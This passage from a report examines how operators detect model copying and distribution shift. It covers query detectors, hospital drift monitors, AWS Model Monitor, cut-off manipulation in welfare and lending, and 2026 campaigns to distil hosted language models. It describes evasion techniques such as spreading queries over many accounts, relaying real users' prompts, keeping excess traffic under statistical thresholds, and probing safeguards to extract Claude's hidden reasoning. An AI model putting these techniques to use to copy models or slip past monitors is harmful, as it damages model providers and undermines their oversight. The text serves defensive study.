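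The two-stage detector is slower than Blacklight because it waits for a group to form. It took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues argue that it still detects probing earlier than counting queries near the boundary would, because a client whose queries gather there is already close to success.

### Copying with ordinary images

A client can also copy a model by querying it with photos from an unrelated collection. These photos needn't resemble one another or lie near a boundary, so the detectors above have little to detect. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) sent 100,000 ImageNet photos to each of five models, including ones for bird species, road signs and eye disease. Substitutes trained on the answers reached 75% to 97% of the original models' accuracy.

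Atli and colleagues then put a filter in front of the model. They trained a second classifier to tell the model's own training images from 90,000 ImageNet photos, and it recognised up to 99% of the copier's queries. Because the classifier is also trained on examples of foreign data, it avoids the difficulty of learning from normal data alone, but it depends on those examples being similar to what a copier will send. Atli and colleagues point out that the filter no longer works if the copier has images like the training data.

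A filter that judges each query alone will also flag honest clients whose images are a little unusual. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, instead compare each account's recent queries as a group with the training data. For every account, their detector keeps the last 8 to 256 queries, represented by the model's internal features, and sorts them by the model's answer. For each answer c, it compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the account's queries with those of the training data:

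d_c = ‖μ_train − μ_account‖² + tr[Σ_train + Σ_account − 2(Σ_train Σ_account)^½]

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The detector weights each d_c by the share of the account's queries that received answer c, then sums the results. In effect, it tests each account for distribution shift. It makes the comparison separately for each answer, so a client that sends only threes and sevens to a digit model doesn't look suspicious merely because the other digits are missing.

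*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version by the same group, allows for honest clients whose images all differ slightly from the training data, perhaps because they use another camera. It moves each query's features part of the way towards the typical features of the classes to which the model assigns high probability. The features of a clear digit from an unfamiliar scanner move close to those of other examples of that digit, while the features of an image that fits no class move much less towards any one class.

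The table shows the percentage of a copier's queries that each method missed when it flagged 5% of honest queries. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

| Model | Honest client sends | Copier sends | Model's confidence | PRADA | Account comparison | With adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | similar digits | clothing | 5% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | similar photos | CIFAR-100 | 34% | 96% | 0% | 0.03% |
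| CIFAR-100 | similar photos | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 70% | 11% | 5% |
| Digits | digits from another source | clothing | 57% | 100% | 8% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | photos from another source | CIFAR-100 | 58% | 49% | 1% | 6% |

PRADA was no better than chance in several rows, since a detector that flagged 5% of all queries at random would miss 95% of the copier's queries. This is consistent with its earlier results, because nobody sent artificial queries here. The account comparison did far better. The adjustment helped in some cases but not on CIFAR-10, and for the CIFAR-100 model it also reduced the queries needed per account from 256 to 32.

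These rates are probably optimistic for honest clients with unusual images. An operator could flag exactly 5% of their queries only by setting the alarm level using those same queries, which wouldn't be available in advance. An alarm level based on the model's own test data would flag more than 5% of them.

When the detector flags a query, the full system returns a random answer. This reduced the accuracy of copies of the CIFAR-10 model from about 90% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. The original models lost at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy, but that figure is for clients who send images like the training data. Random answers also make false alarms riskier than refusals would, because a clinic that receives a random diagnosis may not realize anything is wrong and may act on it.

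The method assumes that honest clients' queries resemble the training data more than a copier's do. In payments, many honest clients would break this assumption. For example, queries from a shop that sells only last-minute long-haul flights would probably resemble the training data less than those from a copier who submits a varied mix of ordinary purchases.

### False alarms for an honest client

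The false-positive rates in these experiments count different units. The table converts some of them into the number of alerts an honest client could expect in 1,000 queries. For PRADA it counts blocks with an alert, and for the others it counts flagged queries:

| Detector and test | Reported rate | Expected in 1,000 honest queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRADA, road signs, alarm level 0.90 | 0.6% of 50-query blocks | 0.12 |
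| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.1% of queries | 1 |
| Blacklight, tested by Li and colleagues | under 0.1% of queries | under 1 |
| Blacklight, tested by Lee and colleagues on ImageNet | 42% of queries | 420 |
| Two-stage detector, ImageNet | 6% of queries | 60 |
| Account comparison | 5% of queries, fixed for the comparison | 50 |

These averages hide large differences between clients. If near-duplicates cause most false alarms, the detector may refuse nearly every query from a fixed camera but none from a client that sends holiday photos. The overall false-alarm rate then depends mainly on how many fixed cameras the researchers included.

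Detection rates are also uncertain because attackers who adapt have weakened most of these detectors, though they usually needed more queries to do so. An operator can't easily estimate in advance how much adaptive attackers would reduce detection, but it can measure false alarms on its own traffic. It can run last month's queries through a detector without acting on the alerts, count the alerts for each client, and investigate the clients with the most. Some of those clients may be real probers, so the alert count is an upper limit on false alarms.

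## Records from deployed systems: hospitals, companies and scores with a cut-off

Most of the experiments so far used shifts and attacks that researchers created, but records from working systems contain changes nobody planned. Hospitals provide detailed records of distribution shift. Well-documented cases of clustering at a decision threshold come from welfare and lending, where people have a strong reason to care which side of the cut-off they fall on.

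### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk and alerts clinicians when the score reaches a threshold. A change in the frequency of these alerts is a shift in the model's outputs.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used a decision threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined the hospitals up by the week of their first COVID-19 case. The table shows some of the weeks:

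| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have caused an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

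Monitoring the share would have detected the change sooner than monitoring the number of alerts. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. In the second week after the first case, it rose to 10.6%, more than three standard deviations above the earlier average, while the number of alerts was still normal. The University of Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Monitoring the share might have given a week or two of warning. But a single hospital's figures would be noisier than these pooled ones, so its alarm threshold would have to be higher.

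PSI would have made the change look modest. With two bins, for patients with and without an alert, the rise from 9% to 21% gives a PSI of 0.10, half the common alarm level of 0.2. A histogram of the full scores would give a PSI at least as high, but not necessarily above 0.2.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Many COVID-19 patients were in danger, and more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care. But hospitals had mostly designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment. The pandemic also affected all 24 hospitals within weeks, so there was no unaffected group to show how many alerts there would have been without it.

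*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers 31,951 hospitalizations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of these and 12.4% of the others, or about six false alerts for every true one. At these rates, doubling the share of hospitalizations with sepsis would raise the share flagged only from 14% to 16%. If the Epic model behaved similarly, an increase in sepsis alone could hardly have doubled its alert rate, so it must also have flagged a larger share of the patients without sepsis. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different thresholds and one counted patients per day while the other counted whole hospital stays.

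In the same study, 13.6% of predictions made in the first two hours of a stay reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A busy night of new arrivals would therefore raise the alert rate even if the patients were no sicker than usual. A hospital can avoid this false alarm by comparing alert rates among patients at the same point in their stay.

### Distribution shift and accuracy on chest X-rays

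Testing whether a shift in inputs coincides with a loss of accuracy requires labels for the whole period. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) uses 239,235 labelled chest X-rays, dated January 2016 to December 2020, from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A neural network predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia, from each image.

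Their most sensitive monitor combined a 512-number summary of each image with the model's 14 outputs. It used MMD to compare 500 recent images with 500 from a period at least 30 days earlier. It detected the arrival of COVID-19, after a delay, and later the end of the first wave. The model's AUC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

The end of the wave probably looked like a shift because the reference period had also moved forward and by then included images of COVID-19 patients. An operator who uses a moving reference should expect a temporary change to cause two alerts, one when it starts and one when it ends. A permanent change should stop causing alerts once the reference data reflect it.

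The stable AUC is only partly reassuring. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so the AUC didn't measure whether the model handled the new disease sensibly. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can affect such labels too. Averages can also hide changes. When the researchers altered the mix of hospital sites in an experiment, the average performance measures changed by less than 3%, but those for individual findings varied more.

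They also used the real images to test how much the mix of patients has to change before a monitor detects it. They took 4,000 reference images and 4,000 new ones, then replaced some of the new ones with images from a single group. Replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, and raised that group's share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, it took 30%, which raised their share from 62% to about 73%. They couldn't explain the difference by how rare each group was, because the pattern reversed when they compared inpatients with outpatients.

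The monitor's ability to detect changes depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase in male patients when men replaced 40% of the sample. If half the patients were men initially, that is a rise from 50% to 70%. With 500 images, it missed even larger increases. The COVID-19 test also used 500 images, so the pandemic must have changed the images far more than a shift in the balance of men and women would. The hospitals in the study produced about 4,000 usable images a month, so a monitor that needs that many has a delay of weeks, even at a large institution.

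A shift can also make a sample of labels misleading. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. The sample gives the correct error rate of 11%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate rises to 19%, but the same sampling plan still gives 11%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that hospitals should monitor inputs even when they have labels, so they know when to change the sample.

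A later experiment shows why a monitor can detect changes that don't affect accuracy at all. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, studied two public X-ray classifiers that turn each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and then compute their outputs as

z = Wh + b

If Wδ = 0, adding δ to h leaves every output unchanged. In these classifiers, 1,013 of the 1,024 independent directions have this property, to within rounding error. When the researchers shifted h along such a direction, a monitor of the internal numbers raised an alert in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised no alerts.

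They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised alerts in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Measures based on the internal numbers predicted the increase in the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) no better than guessing the average increase every time, but one of them was the best predictor of losses in AUC. The choice of monitor therefore depends on which kind of error matters. Both classifiers performed below the standard that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, so the exact rankings may not apply to a better model.

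Records of monitors in daily clinical use are still rare. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), itself a simulation study, found only a few recent reports of monitoring in operation. The AI scribe in San Francisco provided a real shift, but the researchers tested their monitors on resampled notes.

The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (2026) cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks of use. When the evaluators split those weeks into four periods, the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. This variation could be due to chance rather than drift. If each period contained 100 patients with COVID-19 and 400 without, the four values would typically span about 0.06 by chance alone. A hospital would need more cases, or a longer decline, to conclude that the model was getting worse.

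Published hospital cases also over-represent failures that annoy people. The nurses in Michigan complained because they got too many alerts. If a distribution shift had made the model miss more patients, there would have been fewer alerts and no obvious reason to complain. Hospitals that don't look for such failures can't report them, and according to the same review, only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024.

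### Amazon's monitoring service

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that Amazon launched in December 2019 for models running on its cloud. The service records queries and outputs and analyses them in hourly batches. Recording them changed processor and memory use by less than 1%. The service can check inputs for distribution shift and, once the customer supplies labels, measure accuracy. In December 2020, Amazon added checks for changes in bias and feature importance.

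Like the test that Potgieter and colleagues propose, the service's tests for distribution shift allow a tolerance. One compares averages. Another is meant as a variant of the KS test, but it measures distance as the largest difference between two matching histogram bars. If the five low bars each lose two percentage points and the five high bars each gain two, that distance is 0.02. The usual KS distance is 0.10, because it compares cumulative totals and the changes add up. An operator who sets the tolerance has to know which distance the software computes.

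The check on feature importance uses a ranking measure called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Let a(f) be the importance of feature f in the training data. The service ranks the features by their importance in live traffic, then computes

NDCG = [ Σ a(live feature at rank i) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(training feature at rank i) / log₂(i + 1) ]

AWS's monitoring service raises an alert when NDCG, a score that compares how features rank by importance in training and in live traffic, falls below 0.90. AWS's documentation page *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives an example from college admissions. In training, test scores have an importance of 0.70, school grades 0.50 and class rank 0.05. If live traffic reverses this order, NDCG is 0.69 and the service raises an alert.

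In the same example, if only test scores and grades swap places, NDCG is 0.93, which triggers no alert even though the model now relies most on a different feature. NDCG also uses only the order of the live values, so it would remain at 1 if the importance of test scores fell from 0.70 to 0.51 and the other two features' importance stayed the same.

Nigenda and colleagues tested their bias check on the public Adult Income table, which Singh later used to study false alarms. The check estimates its own uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. When the true bias was just inside the acceptable range, it was right more than 80% of the time with about 200 rows. The false-positive rate could still be almost 20%, or nearly five false alarms a day for an hourly monitor. With 2,000 rows, the errors almost disappeared, except when the check resampled only five times. They still settled on 200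 rows and five resamplings, which seems a poor choice for anyone worried about false alarms.

The lessons from more than two years of use are mostly about convenience. Almost half of customers added code to reshape their data before or after the analysis, often because the service couldn't analyse live queries in their original form. About one in three supplied their own analysis software, for example to monitor images or text. This suggests that formatting the data is a large part of the work, which experiments on clean public tables don't show.

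There are also two examples of successful alerts, both about loan models. In one, a bank makes the applicant's age optional, and the monitor detects the missing values. In the other, falling interest rates make larger loans affordable, and a measure of accuracy declines. Neither example names a customer or gives dates or query counts, so they read more like illustrations than case reports. The lessons from deployment don't include counts of alerts, false alarms or missed failures, so outsiders can't estimate the service's alert precision. Amazon decides what to publish about its service, and its customers have little reason to announce that a monitor failed them.

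Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says that the company plans no new capabilities and recommends a set of open-source templates instead. By default, the template for batches of predictions raises an alert when more than 30% of features have shifted. A simpler template for live queries raises one when more than 5% have shifted, or when any feature the customer has marked as critical has shifted.

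For a model with 14 features, the 30% template raises an alarm when at least five features shift, and the 5% template when at least one does. With independent daily tests at the 5% level, the 5% template would raise a false alarm on about half of all days, and the 30% template about once in six years. But the 30% template would miss a fault that sent amounts in cents instead of euros if it shifted four or fewer features. Marking the amount as critical and testing it separately would work better than either default.

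The default accuracy thresholds need the same care. One of the AWS templates raises an alert when accuracy falls below 80%. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a model that approved every payment would be 99.8% accurate and never trigger this alert. The template also checks the F1 score, which combines the precision of the model's fraud flags with the share of frauds it catches. This check would reveal the problem once labels arrived.

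### Poverty scores in Colombia

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poor households and gave each family a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the scores of about 18 million people. Sometime after July 1997, the central government had shown municipal officials the formula for the score. The table gives the estimated drop in the density of scores just above 47, apparently in percentage points of that year's interviews:

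| Year | Drop at the cut-off |
| --- | --- |
| 1994 | 0.03 |
| 1995 | 0.08 |
| 1996 | 0.08 |
| 1997 | 0.02 |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

For comparison, if scores were spread evenly, each point would hold about 1% of people. The first four estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and all the later ones are clearly above it. McCrary's density test is designed to detect this one-sided pattern, which one would expect from officials who already knew the formula.

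Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the resulting scores show no jump at 47. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but when the researchers applied the same formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no benefits attached, the distributions were smooth. Municipalities also hadn't shifted their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods in a way that could explain a sharp drop at one score.

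Politics explains the pattern better. Before officials knew the formula, the number of interviews rose around mayoral elections, perhaps because many voters thought an interview was enough to qualify. After they learned it, the drop at 47 was larger where the previous election had been closer. This relationship appeared in the six months before an election but not in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. It rests on only 132 observations, so the link to elections is less certain than the drop itself.

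Some of the manipulation was far from the cut-off. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day, all with a score of 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods but had the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Monitoring the share of scores near the threshold would have missed them, as would a density test at the cut-off of 47. The researchers found them by looking for families in the same municipality and month with the same score on all four parts of the formula.

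This search flagged about 415,000 people, though the total depends on how much repetition the researchers chose to treat as suspicious. Of those flagged, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half in the 1993 household survey. Searching for near-duplicates can therefore expose clients who already know the rule and stay well inside it. In payments, the equivalent might be a script that repeats one purchase that has passed before.

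The researchers also recalculated every score from the recorded answers. Most matched, so officials had mostly changed the answers rather than the final score. But four municipalities had whole-number scores that the formula couldn't produce. An operator can run this kind of check on a model's log by rescoring old queries and comparing the results with the logged scores.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed over the ten years. The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret.

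### Repeat interviews in Georgia

A welfare programme in the country of Georgia shows how repeated attempts can produce a cluster of scores. The state scores households on their income, assets and other characteristics, and pays lower benefits as the score rises. The largest drop in benefits comes at a score of 65,000. A household that thinks its score is wrong can request another interview after a year.

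*Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) uses records of every interview from April 2015 to June 2019. Scores from first interviews were smooth across the cut-off of 65,000, but scores from the latest interviews were bunched just below it. About 10% of households with first scores just below the cut-off requested another interview, compared with about 30% of those just above. The rate of interviews started by the agency, for example after a birth, did not jump at the cut-off. Scores also did not bunch at two lower cut-offs, where households had less to lose.

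This evidence is unusually strong because the records of first attempts show the distribution before households reacted. A payment company could make the same comparison by plotting the scores of first attempts separately from those of later attempts. If only the later scores cluster near the threshold, the shop's ordinary mix of customers can't fully explain the clustering.

The comparison doesn't show that everyone who tried again was dishonest, because a household just above 65,000 also has more to gain from correcting a real mistake than one far from any cut-off. McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat requests for another interview as attempts at manipulation, partly because the households that made them were much less likely to report livestock the second time. But some of these households may have sold their animals rather than hidden them, and the log records the same new answer in either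 case.

### Mortgage scores and lenders' own rules

A jump at a cut-off can also appear when nobody has changed a score. Lenders in the United States use FICO scores to judge how likely borrowers are to repay, with higher scores indicating that repayment is more likely. The distribution of scores across the whole population is smooth, but Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, found more mortgages just above scores of 620 and 660 than just below them.

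They attribute the jumps to the lenders. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, told lenders to examine applicants below certain scores more carefully. More of those applicants then failed to get a loan. The histogram of loans therefore jumps at those scores even if the histogram of applicants is smooth.

Keys and colleagues had proposed another explanation, that lenders had less reason to screen borrowers with scores of at least 620 because investors were more willing to buy their loans. Bubb and Kaufman found no jump in the share of loans sold to investors at either cut-off. Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would. But 18% of the loans in the main sample from 2003 to 2007 had belonged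 to both kinds of buyer at different times, and the lenders' cut-offs persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. Both explanations involve lenders' behaviour and don't require borrowers to manipulate their scores.

The same mistake is easy to make with a payment log. If an analyst plots only completed payments, the histogram will drop to zero at the decision threshold because the company blocked everything above it. A density test would show an enormous jump there regardless of how clients behaved. The analyst has to include every attempted payment, with the score it received before any decision.

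Outcomes don't establish the cause either. Mortgages just above the cut-offs defaulted more often than those just below, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. Bubb and Kaufman attribute this to lenders checking the borrowers below the cut-offs more thoroughly, but someone looking for manipulation could take it as proof that bad borrowers had pushed their scores over the cut-offs. A payment company could see the same pattern if its analysts reviewed only the payments on one side of a threshold and the rest went through automatically.

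## Case reports: large-scale copying of hosted language models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but a competitor can also distil a hosted model without its owner's permission. The copier needs many answers, mostly ones that demonstrate the abilities it wants to copy, and often builds its prompts from templates, so its traffic tends to be heavy, narrow and repetitive. Researchers have tested detectors of copying on small models in the laboratory. In 2026, companies and US agencies published accounts of campaigns to copy commercial language models.

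### What gave the campaigns away

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying the company's language model, Claude. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt with its answer. The post attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

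Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated accounts would probably not switch in such a coordinated way, although honest developers also try new models.

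These patterns suggest that accounts are connected, but they don't identify who runs them. To identify the laboratories, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations from other companies. It says the metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

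### What the counts include

The reported numbers soon grew. In a June 10 letter seen by Reuters (2026), Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million.

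If both figures are right, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have recognized some of the earlier traffic only later. The count can rise because of more copying or better detection, and it excludes undetected campaigns.

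The counts could also be too high. Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to Claude. According to Anthropic, one such network mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, and some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the requests.

Dividing the exchanges among the accounts shows why a limit on each account's usage would miss some campaigns:

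| Campaign, as described by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 | 850 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI), June | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 | 6 |

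A programmer who works with Claude could easily send 26 requests a day. If many accounts were active for only part of the period, their daily traffic while active was higher than the averages, but in several campaigns the traffic from a single account would still look modest. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute groups of proxy accounts to an organization and act against them together.

### Other accusations and the agencies' advice

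Just Security reports that OpenAI made similar accusations in February, when it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026). In an April memo, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale copying, an accusation the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported.

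In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory on the copying of American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and dates the campaigns back to at least late 2024. The agencies recommend that AI companies look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and monitor three signals in particular:

- how much an account uses compared with what its subscription would suggest
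- new accounts that immediately use the maximum
- individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business

All three have innocent explanations. A start-up might open an account on the day it launches a popular product, or a programmer might subscribe to finish a large project over a weekend. The agencies also advise companies to share information, because a campaign spread across several providers may look small to each one. Their third recommendation, to subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, poses the same risk to honest customers as the random answers in the laboratory experiments.

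Part of the advisory's chronology can't be right. Its list of models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This is a reason not to assume the details were carefully checked, though it doesn't refute the broader accusation.

The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it names, and it argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on chips. ASIS International quotes an analyst who says such beliefs shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not". OpenAI's separate complaint about DeepSeek lends the accusations some support. The advisory may lend less support than it seems to, because the agencies probably got some of their information from the same companies.

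### How the signals fit the three patterns

A copying campaign shifts the distribution of queries within a group of accounts. If a provider answers a billion requests a day, Alibaba's peak of 3 million would be 0.3% of them and would hardly change the overall distribution, even though copying might make up nearly all the traffic from the accounts involved. The provider therefore has to find the group before it can see the shift clearly, and shared payment methods and synchronized timing help it do that.

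Unusual feature combinations are more likely to appear in account data than in prompts. Many accounts are new, and many use their full allowance, but fewer use it all immediately after being created. Dozens of accounts with different names but the same payment method and nearly identical prompts are even more unusual.

A client can probe the safeguards around a language model, because they make yes-or-no decisions. The model's own answers have no single decision threshold, so a near-threshold share can't be calculated for them. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic restricts access to this text because it is valuable for training. In its September report, Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests to learn which ones would reveal the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used what it learned from the few successes to run a larger campaign.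 Counting blocked requests across each linked group of accounts could reveal this kind of search early.

### Comparing prompt distributions

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether prompts alone can reveal copying. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used MMD to compare windows of 1,500 prompts with 20 samples of normal ones. They set the alarm level using only normal prompts. The copying prompts came from four published methods:

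| Copying prompts in the window | Windows with an alert |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false-positive rate is much lower than the 5% expected from how the alarm level was set, probably because each new window's score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less than the single comparisons used to set the level. The normal windows also came from the same collections as the reference data, so they contained no changes from week to week.

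Khilar tested an MMD monitor of this kind on real conversations and got much worse results. The conversations came from a public log of about a million messages, and Khilar treated each internet address as an account. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, with no account busier than a typical user. The monitor raised false alarms in 11.6% of tests without a campaign, although the intended rate was 1%, and caught 60% of campaigns that used a set of mathematics prompts.

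Khilar's own monitor looks for accounts whose prompts change together. Each week, it does the following:

1. Summarize the topics of each account's prompts and compare them with the previous four weeks of traffic.
2. Measure whether each pair of accounts differs from normal traffic in the same direction.
3. Select the group of accounts that most strongly move together.
4. Score the group, and raise an alert if the score exceeds the level set from the most suspicious groups of past weeks.

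The last step is necessary because honest users also act together, such as when hundreds of students get the same homework. A campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group.

Khilar stopped changing the design and then tested it on 17 later weeks. It caught undisguised campaigns built from published datasets in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. Monitors that judged accounts individually had caught at most 1% in the earlier tests. But 17 weeks are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because samples from the same week share events. Khilar calculates that even after 24 weeks with no false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

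The campaigns were also unrealistically large relative to the traffic. Their accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored, whereas 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would make up 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that reliably caught campaigns while keeping false alarms rare.

Prompt monitoring worked better for extending a list of known accounts. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. The test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and it set alarm levels with hindsight, so the figure would probably be lower in practice. Still, the result suggests that a provider could link some accounts through payments or metadata, then use the prompts to look for the rest.

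### Honest groups that look like copiers

A company that wants to know how good a language model is at mathematics might send it every question in a public test set. Khilar simulated this with 3 or 10 accounts. An earlier version of the monitor raised an alert in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it did for copying. The monitor detects coordinated changes of topic, and by that measure evaluating a model looks much the same as copying it.

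Better statistics can't solve this if the prompts follow the same distribution. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like a campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks. The monitor raises an alert on that group as often as it would on the campaign. If false alarms may occur in at most a fraction α of weeks, then

π × detection rate ≤ α

With π at 10% and α at 1%, the monitor can detect at most 10% of such campaigns. The provider needs other evidence, such as a record that the customer registered as an evaluator.

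Monitoring prompts for signs of copying could also miss copiers who use real people's prompts. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers. It also accuses SenseTime of buying recorded conversations from third parties. A copier that does this doesn't have to query the model at all.

Disguised campaigns collect less useful training data, though. Khilar trained small student models on the answers collected by different campaigns, using 3,000 queries for each. Students trained on answers from campaigns that escaped every detector improved at most 42% as much as the student trained on answers from an easily detected campaign.

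A calculation helps explain the cost. Suppose a fraction p of normal prompts would be useful to a copier. Over n prompts, the number of useful ones varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)n), so a copier can hide a small excess within this variation. Khilar estimates the excess that can stay hidden as

√(2p(1 − p)n ln(1/α))

With p at 1.48%, α at 1% and 1,640 prompts a week for twelve weeks, normal use would include about 291 useful prompts, with a standard deviation of 17. The copier could add about 51, or three standard deviations, and would only double that by sending four times as many prompts. The estimate assumes the provider already knows which accounts to watch, so a copier hidden among many others may collect more.

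Providers may also have trouble finding clean reference data. In Khilar's tests, every detector became much less effective when a campaign was already growing during the weeks used to set the alarm level. If the agencies are right that large-scale copying began by late 2024, recent traffic may include enough copying to make new campaigns look normal.

### Anthropic's reported reduction

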